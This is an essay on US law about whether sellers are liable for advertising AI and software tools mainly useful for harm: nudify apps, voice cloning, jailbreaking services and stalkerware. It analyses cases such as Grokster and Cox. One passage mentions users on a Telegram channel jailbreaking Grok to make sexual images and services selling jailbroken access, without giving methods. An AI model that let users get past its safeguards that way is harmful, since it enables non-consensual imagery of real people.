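# Liability for marketing AI capabilities that are mainly useful for harm

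## How an advertisement can make the seller of a tool liable

Capability advertising is any public statement by a seller about what a product can do, including paid ads, app-store listings, website copy, tutorials and the search keywords the seller chooses. Such statements usually cause legal trouble only when they are false. But some AI products are advertised in ways that invite the buyer to wrong someone, for example by digitally undressing a classmate in a photograph or imitating another person's voice. When a buyer does this with the seller's product, courts decide whether the seller is also liable. They mostly apply rules older than the products, and under several of those rules the outcome depends heavily on the advertising.

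The question is hard because a harmful product and a harmless one can use the same technology. A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns a clothed photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), these tools typically run on general-purpose image generators like Stable Diffusion and Flux, which anyone can download. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from one board of the forum 4chan over six weeks. Using a commercial detector, they attributed more than 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to Wan, an openly available video model.

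The commercial sites are harder to trace to a particular model because, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, nudify sites mention generative AI without naming the model they use. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), which began a lawsuit against a group of site operators, alleges that such sites use open models that have been further trained on pornographic images. A nudify tool built on such a model differs from an ordinary photo editor in its training as well as its advertising. Without that training, the main difference may be what the seller promises the buyer.

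Those promises are usually explicit. The San Francisco defendants offered to let users "see anyone naked", and one suggested that "taking her out on dates" was a waste of time when the site could produce the nudes. ISD found site copy about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". It also found photo and video editors that were built for other purposes but that outside articles recommended to readers who wanted to digitally undress someone.

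Nudify tools are the best documented of three product families that raise the problem. ISD counted 181 sites, with an average of about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026 and prices as low as $1 a picture. Display ads brought 2.7 percent of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over three months, while unpaid search results brought a quarter. A rule limited to paid ads would therefore miss most of what attracts customers.

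Voice cloning uses a recording of a person's voice to generate speech that imitates it. A film company can use it to dub an actor who has agreed, and a fraudster can use it to impersonate the actor in a phone call to the actor's parents. It is a dual-use tool, meaning it has both lawful and unlawful uses, and the audio may sound the same in either case.

Jailbreaking means getting an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Some people do this for themselves and share the tricks. Ding and colleagues cite a Telegram channel where thousands of users worked on jailbreaking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images. A jailbreaking service does the work for its customers and charges for access to the result.

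### Three tests for a tool that is mainly useful for harm

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when it wanted to ban devices that break the digital locks on films, music and software without banning general-purpose computers. The resulting provision, section 1201(a)(2) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, prohibits making, importing, offering or supplying a product that meets any one of three tests.

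| Test | Wording of the provision | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock | Features, engineering choices, internal plans |
| Limited other use | "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" it | Customers, revenue, records of actual use |
| Marketing | "marketed by that person or another acting in concert with that person" for circumventing it | Ads, listings, website copy, tutorials |

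The word "or" joins the tests, so a product can be illegal under one of them even if it is legal under the other two. Section 1201(a)(2) concerns locks that control access to a work. Section 1201(b)(1) applies the same tests to tools that defeat protection against copying and other uses reserved to the copyright owner.

Unlike the design and use tests, which focus on the product, the marketing test depends on the seller's conduct, so two companies could sell identical software and only one of them break the law. The test also covers advertising by someone else who acts in concert with the seller and with the seller's knowledge. This would matter for nudify sites, some of which pay affiliates a commission for sending them customers. If a blogger with no connection to the seller of an ordinary image editor recommends it for undressing people, the seller would not be liable under this test.

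Suppose a company sells an app called Hemline, which changes the clothes in photographs. People in the fashion industry use real products of this kind. Section 1201 does not apply to Hemline because the app does not open digital locks, but the same three tests can be used if circumvention is replaced with making nude images of people without their consent.

Hemline's engineers trained the app on catalogue pictures so that shops could show one dress on many models. They built it on an open image model that can also draw naked bodies and never added a filter. That may be careless, but it hardly shows that they designed the app primarily for nudes. Two thousand shops subscribe, which is a commercially significant use even if other customers mostly make nudes. Significance is hard to measure, though, because counting images, users or revenue could each give a different answer. So far Hemline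 passes. Then growth slows and the company buys ads that read "See your classmate without the dress." Hemline now fails the marketing test, even though its code has not changed.

The company can take the ads down. If the shops stop using the app over the following year and nearly all the remaining customers make nudes, the use test will cover Hemline even though its website mentions only fashion. If the company retrains the app on nude photographs and drops its other features, the design test will cover it as well. Marketing is the easiest of the three to prove, since a screenshot may be enough, and also the easiest for a careful seller to avoid.

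Newer laws on AI imitation use parts of this scheme. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows suits over tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent. Ding and colleagues compare two state laws from 2025. Tennessee's 2025 law covers tools "designed for the purpose of creating" prohibited material, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the developer of image technology that someone has used to make such material, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudify app that nobody had yet used could therefore violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Minnesota's 2026 ban forbids the operator of a service to let users nudify an image, whatever the service was for.

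The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on voice and likeness, comes closest to the copyright model. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, the 2025 House version would make the seller of a tool liable only if the tool is mainly designed to make unauthorised replicas, has little other use, or "is marketed that way". The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a later version in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

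Section 1201 also has conditional exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Any similar ban on jailbreaking tools would probably need exceptions too, because safety researchers also try to break models' safeguards.

### Why false-advertising law fits badly

False-advertising law is poorly suited to this harm because it protects buyers from untrue or misleading claims, and somebody who pays a nudify site for a fake nude usually gets one. The injured person is typically a woman who never visited the site. The law could even make the harm worse, because a seller whose tool worked badly could make the false claim true by improving the tool.

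There is some deception on secondary points. Several of the San Francisco defendants purported to require the consent of the person pictured but, the complaint alleges, accepted any image. ISD found sites that displayed familiar card logos but routed payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries. However, a case about the logos would mainly protect the people buying the nudes.

Regulators have therefore turned to unfairness. Under US consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, even if the seller made no false statement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, used this theory in its 2024 case against the AI writing service Rytr. California has its own version, a statute against any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. The San Francisco City Attorney pleaded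 the unlawful and unfair branches but not fraud, and argues in the complaint that the harm to consumers "greatly outweighs any benefits". That argument works only if "consumers" includes people who never dealt with the seller, since the women in the pictures bought nothing.

Secondary liability, or legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, handles the absent victim better. A court first identifies the user's wrong and then considers whether the seller's part in it was serious enough to justify liability. The San Francisco complaint alleges that the operators themselves broke state and federal laws on intimate images, or aided and abetted users who did. Inducement, one form of secondary liability, is actively encouraging others to break the law, for example by promoting a product for an unlawful use. The Supreme Court developed it for copyright in *Grokster* and returned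 to the seller's intent in *Cox*.

Secondary liability is limited because it requires a primary wrong. If a statute prohibits only distribution, a user who makes a fake nude and keeps it private hasn't violated it, so the seller hasn't aided a violation. A special statute can close this gap by making it unlawful to supply or advertise the tool, whatever the buyer later does. But legislators then have to define the forbidden tool in advance, which brings back the problem of distinguishing Hemline from a nudify app.

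### Section 230 and the seller's own words

An online business accused of helping others do wrong in the United States will often invoke Section 230, a provision enacted in 1996. Its central sentence, quoted in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's summary *Section 230* (2019), bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". For instance, a forum is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. This broad protection does not extend to federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, such as those for copyright infringement.

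*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* can protect an online service from claims based on information provided by "another" information content provider. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company that writes "undress any girl" on its home page is the content provider of those words, so Section 230 does not protect it from claims based on them. The phrase "in part" may also cover advertising that a seller writes with a paid affiliate.

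It is harder to say whether Section 230 covers the images. A nudify site could argue that the user supplied the photograph and chose what to do with it. The victim's lawyers would answer that the site's software generated the naked body, which makes the operator at least partly responsible for creating the image. A court has less need to settle that dispute if the claim rests on the seller's own advertising.

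An ad platform is in a different position from the seller, because the seller usually writes the ad. Even repealing Section 230 might not remove all of the platform's protection from liability. Brannon and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that the First Amendment might still block some claims over decisions to host other people's speech, although it probably protects services less than Section 230 does now.

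### Who can be liable, and what the advertisement contributes

Three kinds of defendant can face a claim. The user makes or spreads the image, clones the voice or uses the jailbroken model. The seller supplies the tool. Intermediaries are the firms the seller depends on, such as app stores, ad platforms, card networks, payment processors and web hosts.

State legislators have concentrated on users. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states on AI-made intimate images and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies, whether platforms that host the images or developers of the tools. Suing users one at a time does little about a site with millions of visitors. An advertisement can play three roles in a case against a seller or intermediary.

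An advertisement can be evidence of the seller's intent. A dual-use tool alone does not show what its maker wanted customers to do with it, but an ad may. Even if the seller later takes the ad down, a saved copy still shows what the seller was promoting at the time. Sellers often add a line about consent, and a court then has to decide which statement to believe. A notice that users must have permission carries little weight when the slogan is about seeing anyone naked, especially if the site never checks for permission.

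An advertisement can also be an offence in itself, or an element of one. Under the marketing test in section 1201(a)(2), offering a product to the public for circumvention is enough for liability, even without proof that a customer used it to break a digital lock. A federal law that makes it a crime to advertise secret listening devices applies in the same way to phone spyware.

An advertisement's third role is to put an intermediary on notice. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, pointing out that sellers of nudify tools displayed the companies' logos. They asked the companies to actively look for such sellers and to refuse them once "on notice" of the connection. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what their services were being used to buy, and a processor that sees only a merchant's name could plausibly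 be unaware.

That excuse is weaker for an ad platform, which receives the ad itself. ISD found more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both, had committed to stopping such promotion. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, a report by the online network analysis company Graphika, identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran ads for such services between August 2025 and March 2026.

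Notice matters under rules that depend on knowledge, and it makes continued service harder to defend in public, but it does not make an intermediary liable by itself. In the San Francisco complaint, the City Attorney relied on a stronger kind of notice, asking the court to order web hosts, domain registrars and payment processors to stop supporting the sites once they had notice of an injunction against the operators. An intermediary would then be responding to a court order and would no longer have to judge for itself what an advertisement meant.

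## File-sharing services and the Supreme Court's intent test

The most developed American rules on using advertisements as evidence of a seller's intent come from copyright law. Judges created these rules because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The Supreme Court's three main cases, decided roughly twenty years apart, concerned a video recorder, two file-sharing programs and an internet connection.

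### The video recorder and its lawful uses

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony, four retailers and Sony's advertising agency over the Betamax, a home recorder that people used to copy television programmes. They wanted damages and an order against further sales. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

The majority borrowed a rule from patent law. Selling an ordinary article of commerce does not make the seller a contributory infringer (someone liable for helping others to infringe) merely because some buyers will misuse it. The product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because owners could record a programme at home to watch later, which the Court regarded as fair use. In the studios' own survey, 75.4 percent of owners used their machines this way at least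 half the time, and the major sports leagues testified that they did not object to it.

The studios also argued that supplying the means of infringement and encouraging it in advertisements was enough for liability. They relied on *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which the Court had found a film company liable for an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* that other people exhibited, because the company had "invoked by advertisement" that use of it. The majority called this reading a "gross generalization", since Kalem had supplied the infringing film itself and Sony supplied only a machine.

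Sony's intent had little bearing on the 1984 case because its advertisements urged people to "record favorite shows" and "build a library", neither of which was necessarily illegal, and its instruction booklet warned that unauthorised recording might break copyright law. A case against a company that sold a dual-use product and openly courted infringers would have been harder to decide.

### How Grokster and StreamCast gave themselves away

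Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users copy files directly from each other's computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies that sued them found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The defendants disputed the method and pointed to lawful uses, such as copying songs that musicians gave away or the plays of Shakespeare. A federal appeals court ruled for the defendants. It read the Betamax decision as protecting any product with substantial lawful uses unless the distributor knew of specific infringements and failed to act. Grokster and StreamCast had no central server, so they could not see what users copied.

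All nine justices rejected that reading in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). They reasoned that the Betamax decision prevents courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design or sale alone, but does not require them to ignore direct evidence of intent. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The Court identified three features of the evidence and gave them unequal weight.

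The most important evidence of intent was the companies' pursuit of former Napster users. Napster was an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued, and a StreamCast executive wrote of capturing "the flood of their 32 million users" when it closed. StreamCast sent banner ads to people who used Napster-compatible programs. It also drafted an advertisement that mentioned that a court might shut Napster down and included the question, "What will you do to get around it?" There was less evidence against Grokster, which had put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" or "free filesharing" would find it, and had sent out a newsletter linking to articles about the popular copyrighted music its software could access. The Court inferred from efforts like these a "principal, if not exclusive, intent" to bring about infringement.

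Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had also turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. The Court wrote that this "underscores" the companies' intent, but added in a footnote that a failure to prevent infringement cannot establish liability by itself if the product has substantial lawful uses.

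The Court gave the same limited weight to how the companies made money. They sold ads shown to people using the software, so their income grew with use, and most of the use was infringing. The Court said this evidence "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent", though it was consistent with the rest of the record. Many lawful businesses also earn more when customers use their products more.

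It was unclear whether StreamCast had ever released its most incriminating ads. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this did not matter, because an unpublished draft can also show what a company wanted. Publishing the message is the "preeminent but not exclusive" proof of intent. A seller that advertises discreetly may therefore still lose because of its internal emails. However, a plaintiff usually gets those emails only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and public advertising can supply the facts it needs to survive.

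Another footnote covers customers who never saw the promotion. Once there is proof that the distributor intended and encouraged infringing use, the wrongful act includes "the distribution of the tool" as well as the encouragement. If the same rule applied to Hemline, the imaginary clothes-changing app that advertised undressed classmates, the company could be liable for images made by subscribers who had never seen the ad. The Court did not specify how long after abandoning a campaign a distributor could still be liable for later sales. It required proof that users had actually infringed, so an advertisement that nobody acted on would not be enough.

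In *Grokster*, the Court found the evidence strong enough for the case to go forward and sent it back to the lower courts without holding the companies liable. It did not decide how much lawful use is "substantial", although the studios had asked for a rule against products used "principally" to infringe. Justice Ginsburg, in a concurrence for three justices, considered the evidence of lawful use so anecdotal that this question needed a trial too. By her account, Justice Breyer, who also wrote for three, would have protected a product unless customers would use it "almost exclusively" to infringe.

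The decision's reach depends partly on how unusual its facts were. In *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted that courts would often again see a company attract many eager infringers, collapse over copyright and leave rivals to recruit them. But the AI market could easily produce something similar. When a popular image generator tightens its filters, a competitor can buy ads that appear in searches for its name and promise a tool with no restrictions.

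### Cox and the end of liability for knowledge

Many online services don't try to attract infringers but keep serving them. Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share copyrighted files. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and a subscriber became eligible for termination after 13 notices. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified.

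A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or almost $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court threw out the amount in 2024 but upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product to a known infringer was culpable enough. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), and six justices joined Justice Thomas's opinion.

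The holding has two parts. A service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as with the marketing in *Grokster*.
- **A tailored service:** the service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" noninfringing uses, so that supplying it is itself evidence of intent.

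Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough to establish intent, even if the provider also does too little to stop them. Cox had not promoted piracy, and people use an internet connection for many lawful things. The majority also noted that Cox "repeatedly discouraged" infringement through its warnings, suspensions and terminations. Grokster had also warned some users, but this did not help it, given the evidence that it was recruiting infringers.

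Both routes to liability existed before 2026, but the ruling changed the law by making them the only routes. Law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected a test appeals courts had used for over fifty years, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it could be enough for liability. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) likewise describes the ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions. Without the older test, a copyright owner suing the provider of a dual-use service has to rely much more on what the provider said and did to promote infringement.

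### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the closed list. The Court had said in *Grokster* that the Betamax decision was never meant to rule out fault-based rules from the common law, which judges develop case by case. She would have kept one of those rules, liability for aiding and abetting.

She also thought the majority had made a statute pointless. In 1998 Congress gave internet providers a defence against secondary liability if they had a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. She argued that a provider needs no such defence under the new rule, because it could knowingly sell a connection to a customer who said a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy, without being liable. The majority answered that the 1998 law creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. That is a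 fair reading of the text, but it does not explain why Congress would have protected providers from a liability they did not face.

The Court had set out the modern standard for aiding and abetting three years earlier, in a terrorism case. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), the plaintiffs sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for allowing ISIS to recruit, raise money and spread its views on their platforms. A federal statute permits such suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court unanimously ruled for the companies on 18 May 2023. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the decision as holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The plaintiffs had not alleged that ISIS got any special treatment,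 and the link between the platforms' ordinary services and a nightclub attack in Turkey was remote.

This standard is demanding, but knowledge can sometimes meet it. In her *Cox* opinion, Justice Sotomayor says a court could treat someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, as intending the shooting. But the knowledge has to be specific. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers, who knew that some dealers sold illegally but, as far as the complaint showed, did not know which dealers supplied the cartels. Cox was in a similar position because each notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password could have used to infringe.

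An AI company that runs its model on its own servers often knows much more than Cox did. A nudify site receives the photograph and the instruction, then returns the nude image. It may not know whether the woman agreed, but it knows what its customer asked for. Justice Sotomayor's approach would let a court infer intent from this knowledge if it were specific enough. Under the majority's approach, knowledge alone would never be enough, and the case would depend on how the site was promoted or whether it had other uses.

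### How the test applies to AI sellers

A general-purpose model provider benefits most from *Cox*. People use its product to draft letters and write code, so the service is hardly tailored to infringement, and the provider has no reason to advertise infringing uses. Knowing that some customers misuse the product is not enough to make the provider liable. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* predicts that many kinds of online services will claim protection as general-purpose services. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI among the services the ruling may affect.

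The first decisions suggest this protection has gaps. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two rulings by federal trial courts in California. Both came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither establishes what the companies did.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (decided 5 May 2026), authors sued the chipmaker over a toolkit for building language models. The toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books, and prepared it for training. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many legitimate uses. But the plaintiffs based their claim on the scripts, and the court agreed that the scripts by themselves plausibly had no lawful use. If other courts follow this approach, a company cannot always avoid liability for a harmful feature by including it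 in a useful product. For example, the maker of a photo editor with many lawful functions could still face a claim over a button that only removes clothes.

The other case, *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer had sent more than 100 notices about images on X, formerly Twitter, and alleged that the company did nothing. The court let the claims proceed on 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, noting in a footnote that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But the U.S. Supreme Court had just written that contributory liability "cannot rest only on" knowledge and insufficient action. X can remove a single photograph, while Cox could only disconnect a household, but the majority made no exception for that difference, so an appeals court might well disagree with the ruling. An AI company would be unwise to rely on either outcome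 yet.

*Cox* also concerns only liability for someone else's infringement. If a court decides that a company's own system made the infringing copy, the company may be a direct infringer, whether or not it intended to help users infringe.

A seller who advertises the unlawful use is far more exposed to liability. Under the *Grokster* rule, a slogan such as "see anyone naked" would be evidence of unlawful purpose even if the site also offered innocent photo filters. Proving that a nudify site is a tailored service could be harder, because its operator might point to customers who undress pictures of themselves or of consenting performers. A court would have to decide whether those uses were substantial or just theoretical. If the site explicitly advertises the unlawful use, the plaintiff can win without the court deciding that question.

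The test also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about misuse. If an unfiltered image model has substantial lawful uses, a company that knows about the misuse and profits from it is clearly at risk of liability only if it promoted that misuse or left evidence of the same purpose in its internal documents. This protects developers of useful technology from liability for every customer's misconduct, which was the Court's aim in 1984, but it does much less for victims when the seller is careful about what it says and writes.

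### Where copyright stops

*Cox* does not govern liability for wrongs other than copyright infringement, which account for most of the harm from nudify tools and cloned voices. The majority refused to extend secondary liability partly because the Copyright Act does not mention it, and said that Congress ordinarily creates such liability expressly. That reason does not apply when a statute expressly covers those who assist, as California's law on intimate images does for aiding and abetting. The terrorism statute in *Taamneh* also created such liability expressly, but the Court still interpreted it to require culpable participation.

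*Grokster* has had some influence outside copyright, and the Federal Trade Commission has cited it. But a state court applying its own privacy law need not adopt either the inducement rule or *Cox*'s closed list of grounds for liability. It could accept *Grokster*'s reasoning about advertisements and still hold a company liable for knowingly continuing to serve an abuser. The case for a stricter rule is stronger in privacy law because a woman's lost privacy is harder to restore than a record label's lost income.

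Copyright may occasionally help a woman directly when someone alters her photograph with a nudify site. If she took the photograph herself, she generally owns the copyright, which includes the right to control altered versions. A user who uploads her selfie to the site may infringe that right, and the site's advertising could then support a claim of inducement. Section 230 would not block that claim because it exempts intellectual property claims. If a friend took the photograph, the claim would normally belong to the friend.

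## Phone spyware and the crime of advertising it

In copyright law, an advertisement can help prove a seller's intent, but the seller is liable only if a customer infringes. Federal wiretap law, by contrast, has made it a crime since 1968 to advertise a secret listening device, even if nobody buys one. Prosecutors have used the same statute to convict two sellers of stalkerware, software that lets a customer secretly monitor another person's phone or computer.

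### The four offences in section 2512

The statute, section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, creates four offences, each with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

| Clause | Prohibited conduct | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(a) | Mailing the device or sending it across state or national borders | Those whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secret interception |
| (1)(b) | Making, assembling, possessing or selling the device | The same |
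| (1)(c)(i) | Advertising the device | The same |
| (1)(c)(ii) | Advertising the device in a way that promotes secret interception | "Any other" device |

Intercepting a communication roughly means using a device to capture its contents, for example by recording a phone call. Clauses (a), (b) and (c)(i) depend on the product's design, as does the design test for tools that break digital locks. The defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that the design makes the device primarily useful for secret interception.

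Clause (c)(ii) has no design requirement, so it applies to dual-use tools. Suppose a shop sells a small voice recorder to students who want to record lectures. If the shop advertises the recorder with the line "Leave it under her car seat and hear who she talks to", it commits the offence, even if every customer is still a student. Section 2513 also lets the government seize any device "advertised in violation" of the law, so the shop could lose its stock. A rival shop that doesn't advertise the same recorder for spying can go on selling it.

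A similar clause for nudify tools would apply to the imaginary app Hemline as soon as the company ran its ad about classmates, and prosecutors would not have to find a victim.

An affiliate who posts a seller's banner for a commission could be guilty of the advertising offences along with the seller, and so, conceivably, could a platform that runs the ad. In 2002 Congress extended the clause from printed advertisements to any that a person "disseminates by electronic means", but it also required the person to know what the advertisement contains. A platform that approves ads automatically could argue that nobody there knew.

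Ignorance of the law became a weaker excuse in 1986, when Congress replaced "willfully" with "intentionally" in the statute. Courts sometimes interpret "willfully" as requiring knowledge that the conduct is illegal.

The law exempts communications companies and government agencies, which may need interception equipment for their ordinary work. Since 1997 sellers have also been free to advertise the equipment, as long as they advertise only to those customers. The offences cover only the interception of communications, so an app that showed only a phone's location might fall outside them, even if its seller openly promoted it for stalking.

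### How Bryan Fleming sold pcTattletale

Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale from Michigan. Customers installed the software on someone else's phone or computer, and it recorded video of what that person did, which the customer could watch online. Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law-enforcement agency, began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other sites selling stalkerware in June 2021, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*.

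Fleming was easier to prosecute than most because he lived in the United States and promoted the product himself, including in a YouTube video about catching a "spouse you're worried about". He assured viewers that people with the software on their phones "won't be able to see it".

In November 2021 an agent posing as an affiliate marketer contacted Fleming. Fleming sent four banners, including one that described pcTattletale as the "#1 catch a cheater spy app", and said that more women wanted to catch their men than the other way around. Days later the agent pretended to be a woman trying to install the software on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. The agent then paid $99.99 for a subscription covering three devices and, in January 2022, confirmed on a test phone that the software worked.

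A search of Fleming's emails later that year found evidence about real customers. One had worried in 2019 that a boyfriend would notice the purchase on his credit card statement. Fleming replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan". That answer is hard to reconcile with the warning on the pcTattletale website against using the software unlawfully. The emails also helped the prosecution by showing, as the banners could not, that Fleming knew what particular customers were doing.

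He pleaded guilty in January 2026, but reports disagree about the charge. *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty in rare stalkerware prosecution* (Cluley, 2026) and *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (Malwarebytes, 2026) both list computer hacking, conspiracy and unlawful advertising. The Record describes a single count of "manufacturing, distributing, possessing and advertising" interception devices, which is close to the title of the whole statutory section. *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* (CyberScoop) quotes the plea agreement and describes a charge of intentionally making, possessing or selling a device knowing that it would be used primarily for secret interception.

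That last description closely follows clause (b), so Fleming most likely pleaded guilty to making or selling the software, not to advertising it. His marketing still helped show whether he knew what the software was mainly useful for. According to the plea agreement, he "began directly advertising his spying software" to people who wanted to spy on their partners. The case does not appear to have tested clause (c)(ii), the one that could apply to a dual-use tool.

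Fleming's sentence was light. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and imposed no prison time beyond the one day he had already served, according to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. He also had to forfeit assets connected with the crime. At the price the agent paid, the fine equals about 50 subscriptions. That would be roughly two weeks of sales, based on Fleming's statement, reported in heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, that he had gained around 1,200 customers a year.

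Sentencing guidelines had suggested at most six months in prison. heise online speculates that the judge may have been lenient because no victim submitted a statement. This problem may recur in stalkerware cases, since people who never discover the software on their phones cannot tell a court what it did to them.

Fleming's lawyer told the court that Fleming had not known stalkerware was illegal until his arrest in December 2022. But pcTattletale stayed in business until 2024, when a hacker defaced its website and leaked data from more than 138,000 customer accounts. The company closed because of the hack, long before Fleming was convicted.

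### StealthGenie and the advertising charges

Prosecutors had used the advertising clauses more directly in 2014 against Hammad Akbar, whose company sold a phone app called StealthGenie. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* describes software that could record calls, copy messages and turn on a phone's microphone to pick up conversations within 15 feet. The charges included selling an interception device, advertising a "known interception device" and advertising a device "as a surreptitious interception device". These three charges appear to correspond to clauses (b), (c)(i) and (c)(ii).

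The indictment quoted the company's business plan, which named "spousal cheat" as the market, including customers who "just want to monitor" their partners. It also alleged that Akbar and others had invented the testimonials on the website. Invented testimonials are good evidence of how the company wanted people to use StealthGenie, though not of how customers actually used it. StreamCast's draft advertisements in *Grokster* were similar evidence of intent.

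Akbar pleaded guilty in November 2014, and SecurityWeek's *Man Pleads Guilty to Selling StealthGenie Spyware* reports that he was fined $500,000 for advertising and selling the app. The court also made him surrender the source code, according to Voice of America. *Retailer of Mobile Device Spouse-Spyware App Pleads Guilty, Gets Fined $500,000* (Bannister, 2014) adds that he admitted distributing an advertisement through his website in 2011 and selling the app to an undercover FBI agent a year later. Because he admitted to the advertising as well as the sale, StealthGenie is a closer precedent than pcTattletale for an offence based on advertising.

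The government also stopped StealthGenie much faster. It brought a civil lawsuit alongside the criminal case, and on 26 September 2014, the day before agents arrested Akbar in Los Angeles, a judge authorised the FBI to disable the website temporarily. Although Akbar lived in Pakistan, an American court could reach the site because it ran from a data centre in Virginia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently* describes the later order that permanently banned the app's advertising, marketing and sale. The order to shut the app down probably did more than the fine to help people who had it on their phones.

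### Why there have been so few cases

Fleming's conviction was the first of a stalkerware seller since Akbar's, making two in about twelve years. The statute also covers possession, and in 2014 a California resident pleaded guilty under clause (b) to possessing interception devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 2512*, a page of federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026. These numbers are far smaller than the 100 or more websites that investigators were examining in 2021.

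The statute covers both the product and its advertising, and both cases against sellers ended in guilty pleas, so its wording does not explain the shortage of prosecutions. Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Record that many companies market stalkerware brazenly and openly because they "have been allowed to act with impunity". Many are also outside the United States. Prosecutors need the time and willingness to bring a case, and a defendant they can arrest.

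The guilty pleas are limited evidence about the law, because neither defendant made prosecutors prove at trial what "primarily useful" means. An app with many parents among its customers might have a better defence than StealthGenie did. The two cases suggest that enforcement is the main limit on the statute, at least for sellers as blatant as Akbar and Fleming, but it remains uncertain how far the statute reaches beyond such sellers.

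Galperin expected Fleming's conviction to discourage sellers working in the United States. A study she worked on found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. This small decline came before Fleming's guilty plea, so the plea cannot have caused it.

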